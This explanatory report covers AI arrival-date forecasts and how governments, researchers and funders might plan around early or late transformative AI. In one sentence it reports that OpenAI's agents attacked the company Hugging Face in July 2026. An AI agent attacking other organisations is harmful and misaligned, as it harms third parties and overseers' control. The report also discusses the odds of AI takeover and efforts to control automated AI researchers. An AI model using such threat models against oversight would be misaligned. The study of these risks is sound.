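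It is less clear how long the horizon must be before AI can replace programmers. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone moves the date more than six months earlier. By August the group doubted whether any finite horizon would be enough.

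To measure a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks long enough that the model often fails. By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what its tasks could measure, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Beyond that point, the estimate depends heavily on a few very long tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve.

METR added longer tasks in November. Its update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a week. So 16 hours was the limit of the old task collection and doesn't automatically apply to the new one. But METR had to estimate how long people would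 need for the added tasks, and an error in those estimates would carry over into the horizon.

### From test tasks to real work

When METR announced the measure in 2025, it said it was unclear how the trend corresponded to real-world impact. Figures from inside AI companies now allow a rough comparison. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real in-house tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmark scores are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI one.

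Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and someone who knows the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, the gap shrinks to a factor of three or four, which the trend would close in six or seven months. That delay would make little difference to a forecast for 2030.

A slower growth rate would make much more difference. Naam finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies. If this continues, forecasts based on that trend are too early. But four months is a short period, and researchers may have given the models harder work as they improved, which would hold down the success rate.

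Models also do worse on tasks where software can't check the answer. In METR's November update, METR's staff judged none of the new AI tests that models designed to be useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness is a serious problem for the 2027 forecast in particular, because an AI that replaces every researcher at a company must also decide which research is worth doing.

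Economic effects have been slower still. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. But AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment. One company could have a superhuman AI researcher without changing GDP or employment much, but AI must double the rate of scientific and technological progress to meet Ord's definition of transformative.

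### The November revision

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, studying how much the company's own AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the speedup was 1.9 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

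Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. In August even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then tried several ways of projecting it forward:

- Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7, gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher.
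- Extending the growth in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.

Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, saying that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

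These projections agree partly because they use much of the same information about one company. In August, the AI Futures Project was also encouraged when three methods gave similar dates, but three months later it was listing possible reasons its model had been wrong.

Outsiders can't check the evidence either, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026, in Spanish) reports that METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. But the acceleration could grow if AI takes over more of the research.

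The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR is confident that it was not faster growth in training compute. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

If the true acceleration is 1.3 times, the lowest value METR considers plausible, AI alone would make progress only about 1.24 times as fast. That would have surprised few people. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The report is a good reason to give early dates more weight, but a forecast that depends on it this heavily could return to later dates just as quickly.

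### How earlier forecasts moved and fared

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during much of 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was still writing *AI 2027*, and suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Lifland's median for AI at the level of top experts moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. In a clarification copied on Longterm Wiki, the group later complained about articles implying that it had been confident of 2027.

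In April 2026 the group reversed direction. Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Hassabis also shortened his estimate. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he thought it could be two or three.

The Institute's panel changed its mind much less. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, 74% of participants moved their forecast of AI's impact in 2040 by no more than one point on a ten-point scale. Another 15% raised it by more than that, and 11% lowered it.

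No forecast of transformative AI for the 2030s can be marked yet, but some shorter-term forecasts can. Most of the outcomes below come from Todd, who also marks his own predictions:

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
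| Forecasting Research Institute's experts: longest 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: yearly revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |
| AI researchers: AI solves a major open maths problem | about 2054 | apparently September 2026, but not yet formally validated |

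Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd says his own errors came from expecting progress to slow partway back to its pre-2024 pace and from overlooking that, early on, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Some forecasters expected too much. Todd finds that developments company leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and China has not merged its AI projects, a step it takes by mid-2026 in the scenario. Most forecasters were right that GDP and employment would barely change. This record is a reason to move forecasts of AI capabilities somewhat earlier, but a much weaker reason to move forecasts of AI's economic effects earlier.

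Forecasts from before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 are now mainly of historical interest. In a 2022 survey described by 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using Metaculus's definition. The average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within five years, according to Ord. An older method used the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI would need, then predicted when people would have that much. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces this method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg.

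Vague forecasts will be hard to score even after their date has passed. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, published in October 2026, ends its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report doesn't define AGI. Benaich scores his predictions every year. He rated two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

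## Which arrival date should a plan be built for?

People who need a single date for a plan often use the median forecast. Toby Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, so a government that shared his forecast might give itself twelve years to prepare. But Ord also gives about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years, and a 1 in 10 chance that it is more than a century away. A plan that is ready in 2037 would be too late in the first case and rushed unnecessarily in the second.

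In Forethought, Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts should widen everyone's forecast. Anyone who keeps a narrow range has to assume that equally well-informed people who disagree with them are almost certainly wrong. Many of those experts also give wide ranges. Ord would prefer people to plan for the whole range, which he calls having "broad timelines", instead of arguing over whether the wait is short or long.

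Ord worries that ministers who hear this will feel free to believe whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it won't because the experts find that credible too. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026) of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, Ord explained what the mayor should do if some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect it in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan because one year is too short to build earthworks to divert the lava. It should also start on the earthworks in case it has ten years. A mayor who planned only for an eruption in five years might skip the evacuation plan.

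Ord also warns ministers against waiting for experts to agree. He expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude responses will still be possible. Evidence from the past year supports this expectation, since even METR's study inside Anthropic left a wide range of estimates of how much progress there had sped up.

Ord advises *hedging* against early arrival, which means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for it than its probability alone would justify, because society will be least prepared then. He thinks governments do far too little of this. Wiblin adds that some officials expect AI soon, but that this seems to have almost no effect on what their governments do. Ord suspects that people who already work on making the arrival of AI go well may have gone too far the other way, from hedging to betting on an early date. He isn't sure, because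 it is hard to know what all of them are working on.

Someone who bets on an early date will turn down slow projects, as Ord did. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's future, he thought there was no time to write another. But by his own figures, a book that takes five years to write has a 4 in 5 chance of being in time. A book begun now therefore keeps 80% of the value it would have if AI were no concern, and he had been treating the 20% loss as a total one.

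The same arithmetic applies to any slow project. One with a 20% chance of coming too late is still better than a quick project if it would achieve more than 1.25 times as much when it is in time. If the chance is 50%, it has to achieve more than twice as much. The interview's published summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), puts the possible loss on a five-year project at 20% or even 50%, and says this is easily worth accepting if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact.

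Multipliers that large do occur. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. But someone who founds an organisation today can't know that it will be one of the successes. Ord's more cautious guess is that if the option that seems best before considering AI takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after taking AI into account.

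How much value a book keeps also depends on which forecast is right. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast gives at least a 35% chance that AI will arrive before 2028. If that is right, a book begun today would keep less than 65% of its value, and perhaps far less, because AI could also arrive between 2028 and 2031.

People may avoid slow projects for a worse reason: they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work pointless. Ord replies that feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't show the decision was a mistake.

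### Probability times leverage

The same effort may achieve far more if AI arrives at one date than at another. *Leverage* is how much a given effort would achieve if the breakthrough arrived at a given date. If P(t) is the probability of arrival at date t, and L(t) is the leverage at that date, each date deserves weight in proportion to

P(t) × L(t)

Suppose someone gives AI a 20% chance of arriving before 2030 and thinks their work would achieve three times as much in that case. The early dates then have a weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, against 0.8 for all later ones, so the person should give the early dates 43% of their attention rather than 20%.

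These weights are a shorthand. Strictly, the person should estimate what each possible plan would achieve at every arrival date, multiply each estimate by the probability of that date, and add up the results for each plan. The total then includes the good that a plan aimed at 2030 may still do if AI arrives in 2040.

Organisations replacing their encryption could plan for a single date, set at a chosen quantile of the arrival forecast, because they could roughly estimate what they would lose by being a year too early or too late. People preparing for transformative AI have no such estimate, and they disagree about whether their efforts would have more effect if the AI arrives early or late.

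### Reasons to favour early dates

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives four reasons for favouring early dates. The first is that if AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each of them will matter more, whereas a late arrival would give governments and charities years to notice the danger and pay others to deal with it. This is hard to dispute for the world as a whole. But if Ord is right that people in AI safety are already betting on early arrival, slow projects that have to start now may be the ones this small group neglects.

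Early dates are also easier to plan for. If AI arrives in 2028, it will probably come from one of today's leading companies, use methods similar to today's and arrive under the current US president. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years ago, and that another nine years could change the technology, the leading companies and the balance of power between the United States and China just as much. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he called this general problem "nearsightedness". He thought that specific research done decades ahead might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because it could so easily address the wrong danger.

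That discount applies only to work that depends on the details. People can use money, skills and political influence for whatever turns out to matter, and Ord thought that early labour spent building these up could be worth ten times as much as it otherwise would be. He therefore recommended spending the following decade mostly on such general work, then turning to specific research. That decade ended in 2024, so the specific research is now due even by his old timetable.

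The third reason is that early arrival is probably more dangerous. If AI has a 25% chance of arriving early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and a 75% chance of arriving late, with a 5% risk, then two thirds of the total risk comes from early arrival (7.5 percentage points out of 11.25). Delaney suggests that if someone thinks the overall risk is low, the typical catastrophe might follow an arrival as early as their 20% quantile date.

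But extra effort may do less to reduce a greater danger. People often model the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, on which extra effort makes little difference when success is either almost certain or almost hopeless. On the standard curve, the effect of a little more effort is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. If that chance is 70% for early arrival and 95% for late arrival, as in the example, effort has about 4.4 times as much effect in the early case. If the chances are 5% and 50%, it has about 5.3 times as much effect in the late case. Delaney calls planning for the late case in this situation "playing to your outs", after card players who are losing and so play as if the card they need will come. Two people can therefore agree that early arrival is more dangerous but disagree about which date to plan for, if one thinks the early case is risky and the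 other thinks it is nearly lost.

Delaney's last reason for planning around an early date is that someone who prepares for 2028 will have time to make another plan if AI arrives later, while someone who prepares for 2040 may not if it arrives in 2028. This argument fails for work that takes years however hard people push. A research field that nobody starts until 2034 can't have ten years of growth by 2036.

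Planning for an early date can also do lasting harm. Ord warns that if people keep announcing that AI is about to transform the world and it doesn't, governments may stop listening to them. He is also wary of compromising one's principles to please whoever runs the leading companies or the government, since other people may be in charge by the time AI arrives.

### Reasons to favour late dates

If AI arrives late, the people preparing for it will have more money and more colleagues. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor say the effective altruism community, which supports much of the work on AI safety, has historically grown 10–25% a year. At those rates it would be 2.1 to 6 times as large after eight years, and 5.6 to 55 times as large after eighteen. The top of that last range is hard to believe because, as Ord wrote in 2014,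 movements grow quickly only until they have reached the people who are easiest to persuade.

A community six times as large can achieve more in total, but each member probably adds less. So the prospect of a late arrival is a good reason to recruit and invest now, but a weaker reason to think that one more researcher would matter more if the breakthrough comes late. A better reason to think so is that each person's own abilities grow. Delaney notes that many people in AI safety are still junior and would have far more influence in ten years.

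Some work also has to happen in sequence, so extra people can't speed it up much. A treaty may need several rounds of negotiation, and a career that leads to a senior government post takes many promotions. Ord compares this to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. He was less certain of this factor than of the others, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. If research on AI is similar, having to work in sequence is a reason to value an arrival in 2030 over one in 2027, but it adds little to the case for 2045.

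People should also understand the problem better by then. MacAskill and Taylor note that researchers have only recently begun to analyse some of the dangers in depth, such as a small group using AI to seize power. In another decade or two, researchers might find much better ways of preventing them. But anyone who works on AI safety in 2040 will benefit from that understanding whether or not people today plan for a 2045 arrival, so it is mainly a reason to save some effort for later. People in AI safety may also have less influence by then. Many of them now work at or with the leading companies, and would find it harder to reach the people in charge of a government project or a Chinese one.

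Politics could also be a reason to plan for a later date. Delaney observes that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI may do better to plan for a breakthrough under a later administration. Ord suggests that mass unemployment could eventually make slowing AI down popular, which would make options possible that look unrealistic today.

Delaney finds the reasons for early dates somewhat stronger overall and suggests focusing on the 30% quantile date. That date is about two years before the median on the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord describes, and about five years before it on Ord's own forecast. Delaney admits that this suggestion is very simplistic, and anyone who took it literally would again be planning for one date. Still, it shows that he would lean towards early arrival by years rather than decades.

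### MacAskill and Taylor's estimates

In a rough note published for discussion in January 2026, MacAskill and Taylor tried to quantify one part of leverage. They considered three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

Some work lowers the risk of AI taking control from humans, and other work improves the future if humans stay in control. The value of lowering the risk is the size of the reduction multiplied by how good the future would be without an AI takeover. For example, preventing an AI takeover achieves little if a dictator takes over instead. The value of improving the future is the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance that humans stay in control, since the improvement is lost if they don't.

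To compare the value of the future across the three arrival dates, they assumed that almost all of it depends on reaching a future close to the best possible one. They split the probability of reaching such a future into steps, each conditional on the earlier steps and on no AI takeover. Each cell gives Taylor's estimate first and MacAskill's second.

| Step | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
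| Fewer than 20 people do not gain control of almost everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough of the people in power have good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can strike bargains with people who hold other values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
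| All four together | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

(For 2045 the note prints totals of 0.14 and 0.043, but the steps multiply to the figures shown. With Taylor's corrected total, the future is worth about 1.75 times as much in the 2035 case as in the 2045 case, not 1.93 times.)

Taylor's 76% is an example of how they reached such numbers. If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over all other countries, and China 10%. She puts the risk that a tiny group then takes control at 22% if the United States has the advantage and about 50% if China does. The combined risk is about 24%, which leaves 76%. For 2045 she lowers the American risk to 7%, because slower progress gives people time to guard against a coup, but raises China's chance of the decisive advantage to 50%. Because delay has both effects,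 2035 comes out best.

Taylor's totals for 2027 are four to five times MacAskill's, mostly because she is much more hopeful about the values of the people in power. But the ranking depends only on the ratio between dates, and their ratios are closer than their totals. The future is worth about 30% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case by her figures, and about 55% more by his.

These ratios are fragile because each comes from multiplying small differences between guesses. One of the two is "particularly un-confident" about the estimates for reflection and bargaining. Leaving out that step reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2027 to 19% for Taylor and 30% for MacAskill. They say the short wait might have come out best if they had made the estimates on another day. They consider it more important that people count the value of the future at all.

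Researchers and funders get different answers because they can't use the early years equally well. By these estimates, someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have to lower it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to have more leverage there. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers could do this, because they can start at once and there will be few of them. A funder would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027, since new organisations need time to hire and train people. By 2035 there would be more to fund. If progress is slow enough, funders might by then also be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers that are as capable as human researchers and still under human control.

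For work on improving the future, they tentatively favour 2045. They think humans are more likely to keep control if AI arrives late, and they can't tell whether people could improve the future more at an early date or a late one. But today's AI may be unusually safe because it learns about human values from human writing, and AI that arrives late is more likely to be built by some other method.

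The note covers only leverage, so a reader still has to multiply it by the probability of each date. A researcher who thought 2035 three times as likely as 2027 would need to be able to reduce the risk four to five times as much in the 2027 case before giving that case more weight. The end of 2027 was almost two years away when the note was written and is now about one year away, so even a researcher can finish less by then.

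### A master's degree, calculated four ways

In *Timelines to what?*, on the blog of the funder Coefficient Giving, Trevor Levin considers someone who wants to improve AI policy and could either take an entry-level job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree in public policy. He assumes the degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective until the end of 2036, when the rest of their CV would matter more. He otherwise keeps the effect of a year's work constant.

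If the person plans for a median date at the end of 2033, the two options tie. Starting work at once gives seven years of work before AI arrives. Taking the degree first gives five years that count for 1.4 each, for the same total.

Levin then replaces the median with a distribution, and the degree barely wins. Years after the median now count for something, because AI may not have arrived by then. For illustration, suppose the chance that it still hasn't arrived averages 90% in 2027–28, 70% in 2029–32 and 45% in 2033–36. Starting work at once gives

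2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.45 = 6.4

useful years, and taking the degree gives 1.4 × (4 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.45) = 6.44. The margin depends on the shape of the distribution. With a constant hazard and the same median, the result would be almost exactly a tie again.

Both calculations count only work done before AI arrives. Levin objects that people will make many of the most important decisions about AI, including how to use what it can do, around that time or afterwards, so he prefers to ask when those decisions will happen. He takes rough figures from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later. These dates are later than Greenblatt's forecast for the technology, which gives AI about an even chance of fully automating AI research by March 2031. With these weights, counting up to the end of 2036, starting work at once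 scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. The degree wins by a wider margin than before because the two years it takes up are less important than the years that follow.

Finally, Levin adds leverage. He assumes that work before 2029 achieves three times as much as work in 2029–36, and that work after 2036 achieves a third as much. His reasons are that few people work on the problem now and that they can aim at companies and politicians they already know. Multiplying importance by leverage and scaling the total back to 100% gives 44% before 2029, 24% in 2029–32, 19% in 2033–36 and 13% later. The degree now loses clearly:

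| What the person weighs | Job at once | Degree first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years before the median date | 7 | 7 | Tie |
| Years, by the chance that AI hasn't arrived (illustrative figures) | 6.4 | 6.44 | Degree, barely |
| Importance of decisions up to 2036 | 60 | 63 | Degree |
| Importance times leverage, before rescaling | 90 | 63 | Job |

The last step reverses the answer, even with a multiplier well below three. Taking the degree gains 40% of the 45 points in 2029–36, or 18 points, and gives up 15 points multiplied by the leverage of early work. The degree is therefore the worse choice if work before 2029 achieves more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years. Someone who accepts Levin's multiplier of three should take the degree only if it would at least double their later impact, or if they think less than 6% of the important decisions will come before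 2029.

Levin says his multipliers may well be totally wrong. He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. But he doesn't need them to be accurate, because anyone who finds the case for early leverage even mildly convincing will probably put the multiplier above 1.2.

The degree would look slightly better if it kept raising the person's impact by 40% after 2036. It would gain another 5 points at Levin's leverage for that period, and the threshold would rise from 1.2 to about 1.6. But two years in a job also make people better at it, and Levin holds the effect of a year's work constant. The 40% therefore has to be what the degree adds beyond two years of experience, which is a large gain to expect from a master's course.

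A degree is also one of the safer ways to prepare for late arrival, because a graduate can work on whatever matters in 2029. Levin thinks research aimed specifically at late dates is a worse way to prepare. Researchers who do it now are working on a problem that many others will take up later, and they have to guess what AI and its developers will look like then.

### Same forecast, different plans

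Delaney argues that people should plan for different dates even if they agree on every probability. Staff at a leading AI company can change what it does next month, so they should concentrate on very early arrival. A secondary-school pupil can do almost nothing before 2028 but might be a government adviser in 2040.

Suppose the employee and the pupil both give AI a 40% chance of arriving early. The employee's best plan for early arrival would achieve 10 units if AI comes early and 2 if it comes late, an average of 5.2. Their best plan for late arrival would achieve 2 units if AI comes early and 5 if it comes late, an average of 3.8. The pupil's plan for early arrival, which is to leave school and start campaigning, would achieve 1 unit either way. Their plan for late arrival, which is to study, would achieve nothing if AI comes early and 8 units if it comes late, an average of 4.8. So the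 employee should plan for early arrival, even though it is less likely, and the pupil should plan for late arrival.

Two people who prepare for different arrival dates don't each have to hedge, because between them they cover both cases. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* recommends this kind of specialisation. It says governments and the AI safety community should make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible period, while individuals should work on the period that suits them. Ord thinks it is fine to work towards one date, but a mistake to act as if that date were certain and to let everybody else plan for the same one.

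A group gains from preparing for both early and late arrival even if its members are interchangeable, because the tenth person on a problem usually adds less than the first. Suppose results grow with the square root of the number of people, so that four times as many people achieve twice as much. If the chance of early arrival is 40%, a group of ten would achieve the most on average with three people preparing for early arrival and seven for late. That is 20% better than having all ten prepare for late arrival, the more likely case. If early work also had 1.5 times the leverage, the two cases would have equal weight (0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6), and the group should split five and five.

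Ord sees similar value in different countries pursuing different projects. In the interview with Wiblin, he said that trying to build a European alternative to the leading American AI companies is pointless if transformative AI is two years away, but could be the most important thing to do if it is ten years away. An American official and a European one who share his forecast could therefore reasonably fund different projects.

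A newcomer deciding where to help needs to know what everyone else is doing. In the example of ten people, someone who finds eight preparing for early arrival and one for late arrival should prepare for late arrival, whatever date they think most likely. But nobody seems to have counted how many people in AI safety are preparing for each. Delaney suggests researching this, and Levin isn't sure that the field's current division of effort is far from the one his weights imply. Ord suspects that too few people are working on projects that take five years or more.

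## What changes when arrival is months, years or decades away?

A plan can rely only on measures that will take effect in time. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, but people can often estimate how long a measure will take from how long similar ones took. These lead times rule out most measures if transformative AI arrives within a year, and almost none if it is several decades away.

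### How long laws, factories and training take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Its draft had no rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, so legislators added some during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and developers' duties for general-purpose models began a year later. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties only in August 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

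Duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, are taking even longer. They were due to begin in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Legislators have postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. The last duties will begin more than seven years after the proposal.

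California was much faster. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. In its final form, it requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The governor signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. But Wiener had introduced a stronger bill in February 2024, which the governor vetoed. Counting from that bill, it took almost two years for a law to take effect. Legislators can move faster still in an emergency. The US Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

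Construction and training are harder to speed up. The chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. The developers of two reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia applied for a licence in 2008, and the first reactor entered commercial service in 2023. American doctors spend four years at medical school and then three to seven in residency, which is supervised work in a hospital.

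The table shows whether a similar project would be ready in time if it began today.

| Project | Lead time | AI arrives within a year | In 1–3 years | In 5–10 years | In several decades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act | 45 days | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | 1 year | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TSMC's Arizona factory | about 4½ years | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, enforcement for general-purpose models | 5¼ years | No | No | Usually | Yes |
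| EU AI Act, last high-risk duties | 7¼ years | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Training a US doctor | 7–11 years | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| First new Vogtle reactor | 15 years | No | No | No | Yes |

The table gives no credit for unfinished work. That suits a chip factory, which makes no chips until it is finished, but it is too strict for some other projects. Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, complains that people abandon projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which usually turn out to be worse. She leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Some people who ask her for career advice have ruled out a PhD because AI might arrive before they finish. She replies that a PhD student already has some authority, a flexible job and other students to organise.

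### Under a year

A government that expects AI within a year can use the powers it already has or pass an emergency law. In November 2026 a report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed giving the state new powers to order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and to cap the computing power that a company devotes to having AI do AI research. Independent evaluators would monitor each major developer. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that limits on AI improving itself have to be in place within three to six months, or nine at most.

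To meet that deadline, California would need to pass an "urgency statute", which takes effect as soon as the governor signs it. Legislators return on 7 December 2026, and an ordinary law passed in spring 2027 would not take effect until 1 January 2028, months too late. An urgency statute needs a two-thirds vote in both houses, but Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats in each, so the state could act in time if they largely agree. It would also have to find staff who can judge when a model is dangerous, and companies might challenge the law in court.

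Lead times constrain the companies too. As Wiblin points out, they can't move all their researchers out of California within a few months to avoid a new law, though they would have time to if AI were ten years away.

Congress faces a bigger obstacle, since President Trump opposes binding rules. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes respectively. Even with every Democrat's support, a bill would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. He suggests starting with measures that might attract that many Republicans, such as making companies protect their models from theft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, think the prospects for federal law within months are grim but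 "far from zero". They note that the executive branch can act very quickly, but think it is too capricious to rely on.

AI companies can change some things within days, including who may use a new model, how much computing power goes to safety research and what outside evaluators may see. They can't build a new chip factory in time to affect the outcome.

The most specific advice for individuals comes from *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, by the AI researcher Nikola Jurkovic (2026). He thinks AI far more capable than people could arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows development. He concludes that people working on AI safety should choose projects that will be useful within 6 to 12 months, and that most people in non-technical roles are working on things that won't be. He recommends that they try to persuade AI companies or California's government to slow development. He would have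 them lobby Congress and the Trump administration too, but only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

Technical researchers have more ways to help at this range. Jurkovic recommends that outsiders measure how far companies have automated their research and investigate cases in which models misbehave. He also wants some people to keep working on controlling the first automated researchers, in case nothing slows down.

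Most people can't do any of this. In a year, a worker can build up some savings but can't retrain for another profession. Workers also shouldn't abandon long-term commitments such as pension contributions, because even the AI Futures Project leaves a substantial chance that AI won't have arrived by 2028.

### One to three years

If the breakthrough is one to three years away, governments have time to pass ordinary state laws, and the terms of officials now in power cover most of that period. Laws already under way matter more than new ones on the scale of the AI Act. If the AI breakthrough came in early 2028, the EU's first duties for high-risk AI would be in force, but the duties for high-risk AI built into products would not.

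In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024), Nikola Jurkovic planned for a wait of about three years. His median estimate for the arrival of AGI, which he defined as AI that could do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, was the end of 2027. He divided the wait into two periods. In 2025 and 2026, people would still do most of the research, and their main task would be to find safe ways to hand it over to AI. From 2027, AI would do most of it, and the important choices would be what it worked on and how much computing power went to safety. He thought it might make a large difference whether safety got 0.1% or 25% of the computing power.

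Jurkovic advised readers to write down what they would do by the end of each year and to skip intermediate steps. Someone planning to spend a year at an unimportant company to earn the credentials for a job at an AI company, he wrote, should consider applying there straight away. Researchers outside AI companies should multiply a project's importance by the chance that a company will use the results. He also told readers to look after their health, since working unsustainable hours makes no more sense over three years than over ten.

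His forecasts of events have had mixed success. He expected AI to handle coding tasks lasting several days by the end of 2026, and METR's latest tests broadly support that. He also expected the US government to impose oversight "bordering on nationalization" in late 2026, but that November the Trump administration was still encouraging companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

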